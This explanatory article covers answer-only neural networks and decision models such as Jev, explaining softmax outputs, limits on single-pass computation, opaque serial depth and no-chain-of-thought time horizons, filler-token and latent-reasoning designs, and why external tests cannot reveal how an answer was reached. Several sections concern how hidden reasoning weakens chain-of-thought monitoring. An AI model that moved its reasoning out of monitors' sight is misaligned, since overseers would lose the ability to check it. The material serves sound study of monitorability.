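# Interpreting and verifying neural networks that answer without showing their reasoning

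## What an answer-only network is, and what it would mean to check it

An answer-only network is a neural network that outputs an answer, or a set of probabilities over possible answers, with no written reasoning to show where it came from. The term covers ordinary language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, when a user or a setting makes them answer immediately. It also covers decision models, a type of product that dates from September 2026. A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option and no prose. Software companies use both kinds to sort customer messages, flag harmful posts or pick the next step for an automated agent, because a bare answer is quick and cheap to produce.

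Suppose a customer returns a £48 lamp from an order with a 15% discount, and the return fee is £5. When asked to calculate the refund, the network prints only "35.80".

Fifteen per cent of £48 is £7.20. Subtracting that leaves £40.80, and taking off the £5 leaves £35.80. So the answer is right, at least on the ordinary reading of the shop's terms. But we can't tell from the printed figure whether the network did this sum, a different one, or no sum at all.

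### How a network turns text into probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary that often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A common word is usually one token, while "35.80" may be split into several. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands of entries long in a large model.

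These vectors go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In nearly all language models, each layer moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the end of the lamp question can pick up something from "48", "15%" and "£5". It also transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer's activations are the numbers it puts out when the network is run on a particular input. The network's weights are numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, has about 27.8 billion of them.

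One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end of it the network has a score for every candidate output, and a formula named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores z₁ to zₖ for k candidates, the probability of candidate i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)]

where T, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the top score. Say that four possible refunds get these (invented) scores: 4 for £35.80, 2 for £40.80, which leaves out the return charge, 1 for £43.00, which leaves out the discount, and 0 for £36.55, which takes the charge off before the discount. At T = 1 the softmax gives 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. At T = 2 it gives 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, from the same scores and in the same order. The outputs are positive and sum to one whatever the scores were. The formula alone,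 then, makes them look like probabilities, and whether 0.83 says anything about the chance of being right depends on how the developers trained the network.

In a language model, the candidates are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the probabilities are for the next token only. The software around the network picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. If "35.80" is three tokens long, producing it takes three forward passes.

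Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, for example "15% of 48 is 7.20, so the customer paid 40.80". This text, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input to every later pass, so the network can use the 7.20 instead of working everything out internally. A person can also check the 7.20, though the text may not be a true record of what produced the answer. An answer-only network produces no such text to inspect.

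### A language model told to answer at once

The simplest way to get an answer-only network is to switch off a language model's reasoning setting and add "reply with the amount only" to the request. This isn't possible with every model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has no "none" level of reasoning effort and doesn't return token probabilities.

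Where the weights are public, researchers can go further and reduce the whole answer to one forward pass. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* with Qwen3.8-27B and a smaller Google model, Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each possible answer a single-token code, such as A or B, and told the model to reply with only the code. After one pass, they kept only the probabilities of the valid codes and rescaled them to sum to one. This discarded very little, since in the median case Qwen had assigned 0.997 of its probability to valid codes, and Gemma practically all of it.

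The result behaves like a decision model, although nobody trained it to be one. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open configurations as decision models, and five of them were plain Qwen models with the probabilities read off in this way.

### Decision models

TypeSafe AI, a start-up, released the first commercial decision model, Jev, in mid-September 2026. The company calls this kind of model a "System One model", after psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Willison (2026) preferred "decision model" in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, and much of the research since has used that name or a variant.

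A request to Jev consists of a state and questions about it. The state is the material to judge, either a text or a set of named fields such as a customer record. There are three types of question. A Choice asks for one of up to 255 options. A Score asks where the state falls on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, each with a description. A Noul (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution) asks whether something is true. One request can include many questions about the same state, and Jev answers each in isolation.

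Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models on one's own computer, published a worked example of a request in the same format. The state is a support ticket that reads, "I was charged twice. Please refund the extra payment." The replies come from Nimble, an open model with the same interface as Jev.

| Type | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which team should handle this ticket? | billing 0.985, technical 0.012, other 0.003 |
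| Noul | Does the customer explicitly ask for a refund? | 0.997 |
| Score | How urgent is this ticket? | Routine 0.378, Soon 0.429, Urgent 0.193; score 0.815 |

The 0.815 is the average of the levels, numbered 0, 1 and 2, weighted by probability (0.429 × 1 + 0.193 × 2). A program that received only this number would treat the ticket as a fairly clear "Soon", even though the model had spread its probability over all three levels.

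Choice and Score replies also include a "confidence", but the word can refer to different quantities. Jev's formula, for K options with top probability p, is (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. It would give 0.978 for the billing answer, but Nimble's reply has 0.922, which fits a different formula based on how spread out the whole distribution is. Brom (2026) shows in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that with three or more options, the two kinds of formula can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

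Brom describes Laya, a decision model with public weights that can take a different list of options on each call. An older-style classifier can't do this because it has one fixed output per category. Laya's input contains the question, the options and the state in one sequence, with a marker token before each option. After the layers have mixed information across the whole sequence, the same small function turns the vector at each marker into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A caller can therefore add an option without retraining the model.

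Jev may or may not work like this, because TypeSafe AI has not published its architecture, size or training data. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent it 10,000 requests and tried to reconstruct the design from the replies, but this is informed guesswork. The company does state a training goal. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls the method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and says that it optimises for honest probabilities. Brom points out that ordinary language-model training, in which a model learns to predict the next token and to please human raters, does not require the model's probability for an answer to match how often that answer is right.

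The appeal is mostly speed and price. Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, and Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests for under $10. In its *Introduction*, TypeSafe AI says the product is for judgements that "a highly knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds", and that anything longer should be split into separate questions and the answers recombined in code. The company also tells customers to keep arithmetic in code. By that advice, nobody should ask Jev the lamp question in one piece, though the interface allows it.

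Imitations appeared within days. A week after the launch, Willison was pointing to Kev, a set of open models built on Qwen, and by the end of September Ollama was distributing Nimble and two small models from Together AI. OpenAI released a Decisions API, running on its GPT-6 Luna model, in beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October, according to its changelog. It has the same three question types as Jev and also accepts images, according to Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*. Microsoft followed on 9 October with a model that Jaloza (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, describes as a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for single-pass decisions. Its successor, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 18 November, is built on Google's Gemma 4 instead. These products have roughly the same interface, but that is no evidence that they reach answers in the same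 way.

### What "can't hallucinate" amounts to

Almeida's launch post says that Jev "can't" hallucinate and never makes type errors. A type error is a value of the wrong kind for the program that receives it, such as a sentence where the program expects one of three labels. The claim about type errors is sound because the softmax runs only over the caller's options and so assigns no probability to anything else.

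The claim about hallucination holds only if the word means "returning something that is not on the list". Most people use it for a false statement that looks just like a true one, and Jev can certainly return those. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents, Deußer and colleagues measured 79.7% accuracy, so about one message in five got a perfectly valid label that was not the correct one. (Some of the 77 intents overlap, and a few of those errors may be arguable.)

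A fixed list of answers also allows an error that free text does not. If the right answer is missing, the probabilities still sum to one over the wrong ones. A decision model offered only £40.80, £43.00 and £36.55 for the lamp must rank one of them highest, even though all three are wrong. Adding a "none of these" option reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. CLINC150, another test in the same study, mixes 150 kinds of request with messages that fit none of them, and includes an explicit option for those messages. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of them and assigned the rest to categories where they did not belong.

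### Four questions about one answer

Someone who asks whether to trust "35.80" could be asking any of four questions, and evidence that settles one may help little with another.

They could mean checking whether the answer is right. Anyone with a calculator and the shop's terms can do that without looking at the network. But the check is only as good as the terms. If the shop waives the £5 for faulty goods and the lamp was faulty, then £35.80 is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

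They could be asking how often answers like this are right. Measuring that takes a batch of past answers and the correct answers to compare them with. If a clerk checks 1,000 refunds and finds 970 correct, the shop learns how accurate that batch was, but not which refunds in the next batch will be wrong. A probability on each answer sorts the answers into finer groups. The usual standard for these probabilities is calibration, where about 80% of the answers given 80% are right. Jev does well by that standard on many public datasets, but Brom's point that the number supports a claim about many decisions, not a particular one, still applies. Somebody also has to decide which answers count as "like this", because a record on single-item orders may not carry over to orders with two discounts.

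Or the question could be how the network computed the answer, or whether the same method would work on other inputs. These two are easy to run together. Here are three methods that all produce the right refund for the lamp:

| Method | £48, 15% off, £5 charge | £100, 15% off, £5 charge | £48, 25% off, £5 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off the stated discount, then the charge | 35.80 | 80.00 | 31.00 |
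| Always take off 15%, then the charge | 35.80 | 80.00 | 35.80 |
| Always take off £12.20 | 35.80 | 87.80 | 35.80 |

Only the top row is right in every column. If the shop has only ever run 15% discounts, the middle method will have a perfect record on past orders, but it will fail on the first day of a 25% sale. A high success rate therefore does not show that a method generalises. A real network may not contain rules as simple as these three. It might combine a rough estimate with a remembered pattern, in proportions that vary with the price.

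Knowing the method does not guarantee a right answer. A shop's refund program might subtract the £5 before applying the discount. It would then pay out the wrong amount, £36.55, even though we could inspect every line of its code.

The lamp example is easy to check because it has a right answer that takes little work to find. Many of the judgements that companies give to decision models are harder to check. Willison had Jev rate each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", and Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest. No calculation can settle whether that ranking is correct, and there is no set of correct answers to compare it with. A checker would want to know which associations with the cities' names produced the ranking, and whether they would also affect the score of a job applicant with an East Palo Alto address, but Jev gave only a number between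 0 and 1 for each city.

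## How much a network can work out before it writes anything

Working out the lamp refund by hand takes three steps in order. A network that prints only "35.80" has to do those steps, or whatever it does instead, while its layers run. It performs billions of multiplications in that time, but most of them run in parallel, so the tighter limit is on how many operations it can do one after another.

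### Side by side and one after another

Someone adding up eight prices alone does seven additions in a row. With three helpers, they can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, and finish in three rounds. With enough helpers, a thousand prices take ten rounds. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are even better at this kind of job. Attention, the part of each transformer layer that moves information between positions, can combine numbers from the whole text in a single layer.

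Other jobs are harder to divide, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups as the cups are swapped two at a time. Someone following the ball needs to know where it was after the eighth swap to say where it is after the ninth. Several people working at once can still save time by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, each into one rearrangement of the cups, and then merging the rearrangements in the same way. This handles 1,000 swaps in ten rounds and a million in twenty. But nobody knows a practical way to handle lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds, and a network has a fixed number of layers.

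Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one forward pass can't solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰. This class is defined using threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a set number. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. The proof lets the precision of the transformer's numbers grow slowly with the length of the input, which is a looser limit than the fixed 16 or 32 bits of real networks.

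Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than a class named NC¹. If they are right, following the ball through any number of swaps lies outside TC⁰. On similar assumptions, a single pass can't solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every set of logical conditions whether they can all be true at once. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

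Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem concerns exact solutions for large enough inputs, and that a transformer may solve small cases easily. The theorem doesn't specify how many swaps would make a particular network lose track of the ball, and it doesn't rule out a network working out a three-step refund before it writes anything.

### Why writing helps

If the network writes down the ball's position after every swap, each written token goes back in at the bottom layer, so a result from the top layer in one pass is available at the start of the next. A thousand swaps then take a thousand passes, with each pass handling only one swap.

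Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds, and it depends on how many steps the network may write:

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About the logarithm of the input length | Slightly more at best; they found no concrete problem where it helps |
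| In proportion to the input length | Any process with a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
| Up to some power of the input length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. "Can" also means that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

An answer of several tokens is already a very short chain of thought. If "35.80" takes three passes, the third can use the "35" from the first. This isn't much help, though, because the leading digits come first and can depend on carries from later digits. Deußer and colleagues' set-up for Qwen removes even this help by giving each option a one-token code.

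TypeSafe AI advises splitting longer judgements into separate questions. This allows more serial steps, as writing out intermediate results does, because the customer's program can feed each result into the next pass.

### Putting a number on depth

The theorem applies equally to all transformers, so we can't use it to compare them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that allows such comparisons. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do between consecutive points where a person could read an intermediate result. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so the longest such computation is one forward pass.

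To measure how much a network can work out before it writes anything, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rewrite it as a circuit of gates that each do one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they use the depth of the shallowest one. They exclude circuits that are enormous compared with the network, because otherwise a giant table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit.

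Their smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights, adds them in two rounds, and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in two rounds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

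For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the same method gives a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. That bound is 11,442 for a 64-token refund request and 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. The method gives only an upper bound because finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable. Depth here counts single additions and multiplications, so the model has far fewer than 11,442 reasoning steps available for the refund request, though that depth is still more than enough for a short sum.

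Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this takes judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) suggests a fixed rule. Roughly, a point counts as readable if the model outputs text there and first learned to do so by imitating human material. Later training doesn't change the count, even if it makes the text illegible in practice. The depth is therefore easy to calculate before training, but a model with a low depth may still have an illegible chain of thought.

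Redwood Research, where this second group works, gives a rule of thumb for the depth of a standard transformer. It multiplies the number of layers by (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17), where d is the length of the vectors, T is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Because the formula uses only the logarithms of d and T, adding layers is the main way to make such a model deeper. Redwood found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years and that none with an ordinary chain of thought exceeds 17,000.

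### How hard a problem fits

A network's depth limits how much it can work out before it writes anything, but a badly trained network can fall far short of that limit. To measure what models can do in practice, researchers borrow the 50% time horizon from work on AI agents. They collect problems, estimate how long each would take a person, and have the model answer each one without writing out any reasoning first. Then they fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

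The measured time horizon depends heavily on the human solution times used. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a median participant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Greenblatt thought the estimates seemed roughly reasonable, but they are not measured times.

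*Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, applied the measure to a broad set of benchmarks, including sudoku, exam questions, code and chess puzzles. It estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The researchers used data on models released between 2019 and April 2026 to forecast horizons of over 7 minutes by 2028 and of 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

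That forecast was soon out of date. In September the same team tested GPT-6 Astra and published *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. They set the model's reasoning effort to low and told it to give its answer as the first token. It produced essentially no reasoning tokens.

The researchers estimate that the new horizon is "probably" 15 to 40 minutes. They are unsure because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left little data for fitting the curve. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the curve gave 150 minutes. The researchers then invented ten benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When a reader asked what justified the assumption, they replied that the curve was uninformative without it and that Astra already failed many shorter puzzles. That seems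 fair, but the estimate depends heavily on the number of invented benchmarks. With one instead of ten, the median is over an hour.

The raw scores are firmer evidence than the pooled horizon. They also show how uneven the improvement was.

| Answering at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups, each depending on the last | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
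| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The lookup chains are the task most like the cups, and Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten steps. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because ten steps is short for a deep network. But it does show that an instant answer need not come from a single step of recall.

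The UK's AI Security Institute measured the same ability using only mathematics problems, and published its results in December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

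The September estimate of 40 minutes and the Institute's estimate of 15 to 40 minutes are not directly comparable. The September figure pools many kinds of task, and a person who is slow at sudoku may be quick at exam questions. The Institute's figure is for a strong student working in one subject, and a weaker student would need longer for the same problem. The September team's median estimate for competition mathematics alone was 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41, which is close to the Institute's figure, while its median estimate for KenKen was 15 seconds.

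A network does not need to carry out 40 minutes' worth of human steps to solve a problem that takes a student 40 minutes. The student may spend most of that time looking for a method that the network has met thousands of times in training. The horizon measures how difficult a problem the network can solve unaided, but it is weak evidence of how the network solves it.

Much of the rise in models' ability to reason without writing could come from better use of the same layers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining can improve without adding layers to the model.

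### Room to work without words

A network can also do more computation if the text contains more tokens, even when those tokens carry no information about the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* by inserting filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a fixed list of animals, just before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, and the model had to answer immediately after it. In the main comparison, the prompt also contained ten solved examples with filler in the same place, and the baseline used the same examples without filler.

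Filler tokens add width but very little depth. Each one has its own vector at every layer, which the network can use as extra workspace. But filler tokens don't carry the network's results back to the first layer, as the tokens it writes itself do. By the formula for Gemma 3 27B, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to a depth of more than 11,000.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. With counting numbers as filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on nested arithmetic. The abstract reports gains of up to 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let users insert filler at the start of the reply, and the researchers warn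 that this may have biased the comparison.

Filler did not consistently help every model. GLM-5 showed no significant change on either task, and GPT-5.5 already scored above 98% on both, leaving little room for improvement. Qwen3-235B got about 11% of the nested sums right, and none of 17 kinds of filler improved that score. On multiplication, some fillers raised its accuracy and others lowered it. The fillers that lowered it most when the prompt had no examples raised it most when the prompt had ten. Using lists of words as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to nearly zero, because the model dropped the short answer format and produced long outputs.

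To see what happens inside the model, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler made of animal names helped a lot on this task, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. The researchers then used activation patching, copying the activations at the filler tokens from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them in layers 0 to 30 of the model's 94 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, but copying them from layer 70 on reduced accuracy. Patching a single position was never enough, so whatever helps is spread over the whole stretch of filler.

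Small models called probes were trained to predict the right answer from the activations at the filler tokens. From layer 15 on, the probes did better when the filler was animals than when it was Fibonacci numbers or when there was no filler. The filler positions therefore hold information about the problem, though the network may not use it.

Extra calculation doesn't fully explain why filler helps. On multiplication without solved examples, the gain remained even when the researchers blocked the filler from receiving any information from the text before it, so the network can't have been working on that particular question at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how attention spreads over the text. They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler, but reinforcement learning gave the model only strong preferences among fillers and no advantage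 that lasted at test time.

Astra's results with filler are similarly mixed. In the September tests, 500 counting tokens raised its 77.1% score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points. On a test listed as "Scheming (Numeric)", ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

### Networks built to reason in activations

Adding filler leaves the network unchanged. Other researchers have trained or redesigned networks to do more of their reasoning in activations, and some of these designs remove the limit on serial steps.

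The mildest approach, internalised chain of thought, keeps the architecture and changes only the training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) began with a model that wrote out its reasoning steps and deleted more of them as training went on. According to Baherwani and colleagues, the final model solved over half of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with no written reasoning. The network has as many layers as before, so its opaque serial depth is unchanged.

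Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the network's final vector back into it instead of turning that vector into a token. The network can repeat this many times before it writes anything, and each repetition adds the depth of another full pass. With ten such steps, the depth of the 60-layer example above would rise from 5,160 to 51,600, three times that of the deepest open model in Redwood's survey.

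A looped transformer, such as the design that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Sixty layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once, so a modest amount of looping stays within the depth range of ordinary models. Looping is a concern because a developer can increase the number of loops without adding weights. Some designs also vary the number of loops, and therefore the depth, from one input to the next.

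More variants followed in 2025 and 2026. Some feed back a blend of several tokens instead of one. "Abstract" chain of thought produces tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Full-bandwidth transformers can pass unreadable state along the whole length of a text. Under Redwood's rule, none of these intermediate states count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a model that stores activations in a memory and reads them again in later conversations. The size of the network then doesn't limit the depth, because each conversation can build on unreadable work from the one before.

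There are commercial reasons to want networks that reason in long chains of hidden steps. Baherwani and colleagues note that current chips process a given text more efficiently than they generate a new one token by token, so moving work out of the written reasoning may save money. But such networks give up some of the parallel computation that makes transformers practical to train at huge scale, a drawback Merrill and Sabharwal identified. They also suggested that any equally parallel design would have limits similar to a transformer's.

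Outsiders can't tell how far the leading companies have gone in this direction. Redwood writes that it is unclear why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, but that public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture having played a significant part. Calculating the depth would settle that point, and it requires only a description of the design, not access to the weights. Redwood wants developers to publish the figure. Jev's architecture is also secret, and the same calculation would give its customers an upper limit on how many consecutive steps can go into producing one of its probabilities.

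## Why tests from outside do not show how an answer was reached

If we knew a network's depth, we would know how long its computation can be, but not which computation it performs. Asking it many questions and marking the answers shows how often it is right on questions like those, but can't identify the procedure it uses, because different procedures can give the same answers.

### One score, many procedures

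The shop that had only ever run 15% discounts couldn't spot a network that always takes off 15%. A new return fee can hide a fault in the same way. If the shop introduced its £5 fee only last week, a network that applies the discount but ignores the fee will get all 1,000 older refunds right but wrongly print "40.80" for the lamp. Testing it on another 10,000 old orders would not reveal the fault, because they also predate the fee.

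Testing orders with a fee would expose this network, but some other wrong networks would still pass. Suppose the shop tests three prices, £20, £48 and £100, each with 15% off and the £5 fee. For a price P, the right formula is 0.85P − 5. But 0.85P − 5 + c(P − 20)(P − 48)(P − 100) gives the same three answers for any value of c, because the extra term is zero at each tested price. With c = 0.001, the second formula gives £26.80 for a £60 item instead of £46. If the shop adds a fourth price, multiplying the extra term by (P − the fourth price) gives wrong formulas that pass all four tests, and the same method works for any finite number of tests.

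A trained network is unlikely to contain that formula, because training favours some procedures over others. But several plausible procedures may still fit the results, and the score does not help to choose between them.

An imperfect score also doesn't show why a network makes errors. If 4% of returns carry a fee, a network that ignores fees scores 96%. A network that subtracts fees correctly but makes mistakes on a random 4% of returns gets the same score. If the shop starts charging the fee on every return, the first network's score drops to zero, while the second's stays at 96%.

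Even testing the network on every possible order would not show how it calculates a refund. It could multiply the price by 0.85 and subtract £5, or it could work out the 15% discount, subtract that from the price, and then subtract £5. Both methods always give the same result, so outside tests can't show which one the network uses. A shop that only wants correct refunds doesn't need to know which.

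Tests are better at ruling out procedures than at confirming them. A wrong answer on one order with a fee is enough to show that a network isn't following the shop's rule, but only if the tests include such an order. The most useful tests are those on which the suspected procedures would give different answers.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran a test of this kind on open decision models, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On an ordinary set of sentence pairs, Tev1-0.8B, a small model from Together AI, scored 86.3%, and the larger Clef-Flash-9B scored 88.3%. Delaunay then tested the models on HANS, a set published in 2019 to catch networks that rely on shared words. For example, "The nurse beside the driver slept" contains the words "the driver slept" but doesn't imply that the driver did. The gap between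 the two models grew from 2 points to 26 on HANS, where Clef-Flash scored 92.3%, Tev1 scored 66.3%, and guessing would get 50%. Tev1's average confidence on HANS was still 0.876. Many of its errors were on pairs where the second sentence copied an unbroken stretch of the first.

### The MMLU puzzle

Jev did unexpectedly well on MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and Deußer and colleagues had to work out why. TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet Jev did better on the subjects that mostly need calculation, such as algebra and physics, than on the rest. Two open models did worse on the calculation subjects than on the rest.

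| Accuracy | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, calculation-heavy subjects | 94.3% | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.8% |
| C-Eval, calculation-heavy subjects | 81.4% | 74.4% | 46.2% |
| C-Eval, other subjects | 84.9% | 81.2% | 56.6% |
| MMLU calculation, options rotated | 94.3% | 74.4% | 55.1% |
| MMLU calculation, question withheld | 31.5% | 35.1% | 30.4% |

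The open models' results suggest that MMLU's calculation questions are not simply easy. On C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, all three models did worse on calculation than on the other questions. Jev works best in English, but a general weakness in Chinese would lower both of its C-Eval scores without reversing their order.

MMLU's questions have been public since 2020, so they may have been in Jev's training data. To test for this, Deußer and colleagues changed the 2,207 calculation questions in two ways. In one version, they moved every option to a different letter, so a network that had memorised only the correct letter for each question would choose wrongly. Jev's accuracy didn't change, so memorised letters can't explain its score.

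The other version left out the question and gave only the subject and the four options. A network that recognised the set of options, or could guess which one looked right, would still score well. Jev fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing and below the 37.3% it got on C-Eval under the same condition. Its high score therefore depends on having the question.

Both results could come from a network that works the problem out, or from one that has memorised the question together with the text of its answer and can find that text whichever letter it appears under.

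Changing the numbers in a question would show whether the network recalls the answer or calculates it. If the exam included the lamp question with £35.80 as one of the options, we could change the price to £60, which makes the right answer £46, and keep £35.80 on the list. A network that calculates should choose £46, while one that recalls a stored answer will probably choose £35.80 or guess. Deußer and colleagues call this kind of change the decisive test, but they left it for future work. Even this test wouldn't show which calculation the network does.

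For now, they consider exposure to MMLU in training the most plausible explanation. Jev's scores give this some support, since it got 94.8% in MMLU's high-school mathematics but 59.6% in the C-Eval subject of the same name. But calculation in a single pass is also plausible, given how much competition mathematics GPT-6 Astra can do without written working.

Memorisation on this scale does happen. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, five solved examples and an algebra question from MMLU. The model answered the question and then wrote out the next three questions of the test in order, with their options and correct answers. It also reproduced 80.1% of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, together with their reference answers. Counting all of those as wrong lowered its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. This correction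 is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. Nobody can run the same check on Jev, because it writes no text.

The same researchers also used a benchmark that changes details of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% of attempts at the altered ones. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks were harder. Testing Jev with changed numbers would have the same problem unless the new sums were about as hard as the old ones.

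### Shuffling the options

Jev's MMLU score stayed the same when the options moved, but a score can stay the same even when many answers change. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual answers in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. They gave 1,700 difficult questions, 500 of them from law exams, to two versions of Jev, twelve imitations of it and six language models. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders, and each option kept its label when it moved.

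Jev's accuracy stayed close to 50%, varying by only about 1.5 points, but its individual answers were much less steady. Reversing the order of the options changed 409 of Jev 1.14's answers, for a net gain of only seven correct ones. Of the changed answers, 113 went from right to wrong, 120 went from wrong to right, and 176 went from one wrong answer to another.

Over the eight orders, Jev 1.14 went wrong at least once on 27.8% of the questions it had first got right. Some of this is ordinary variation, because Jev doesn't always give the same answer to an identical request. But when asked eight times in the original order, it lost only 8.8% of its right answers. The twelve imitations were far more repeatable, losing at most 1.3% of their right answers when the order stayed fixed, but they lost between 23.2% and 64.2% when it was shuffled.

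Four of the language models, which ran with low reasoning, kept more of their right answers than Jev, and two kept fewer. The problem is also smaller on easier questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU on which Jev averages about 86%, the two Jev versions lost 8.7% and 10.2% of their initial right answers. In the MMLU puzzle, if Jev got 94.3% right in both orders, at most 5.7% of the questions can have gone from right to wrong. The rotation test still rules out memorised letters, but it doesn't show that every answer stayed the same.

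Asking in several orders and taking the most common answer raised Jev's accuracy by only about one percentage point over a single request. A vote can recover the right answer only if some of the orders produce it, and on more than half of the law questions where Jev's choice changed, none of the eight orders produced it.

Agreement isn't strong evidence of correctness either. Jev gave the same answer in all eight orders on just under 60% of the questions, and more than a third of those answers were wrong. A refund network that ignores the fee would also choose £40.80 in all eight orders.

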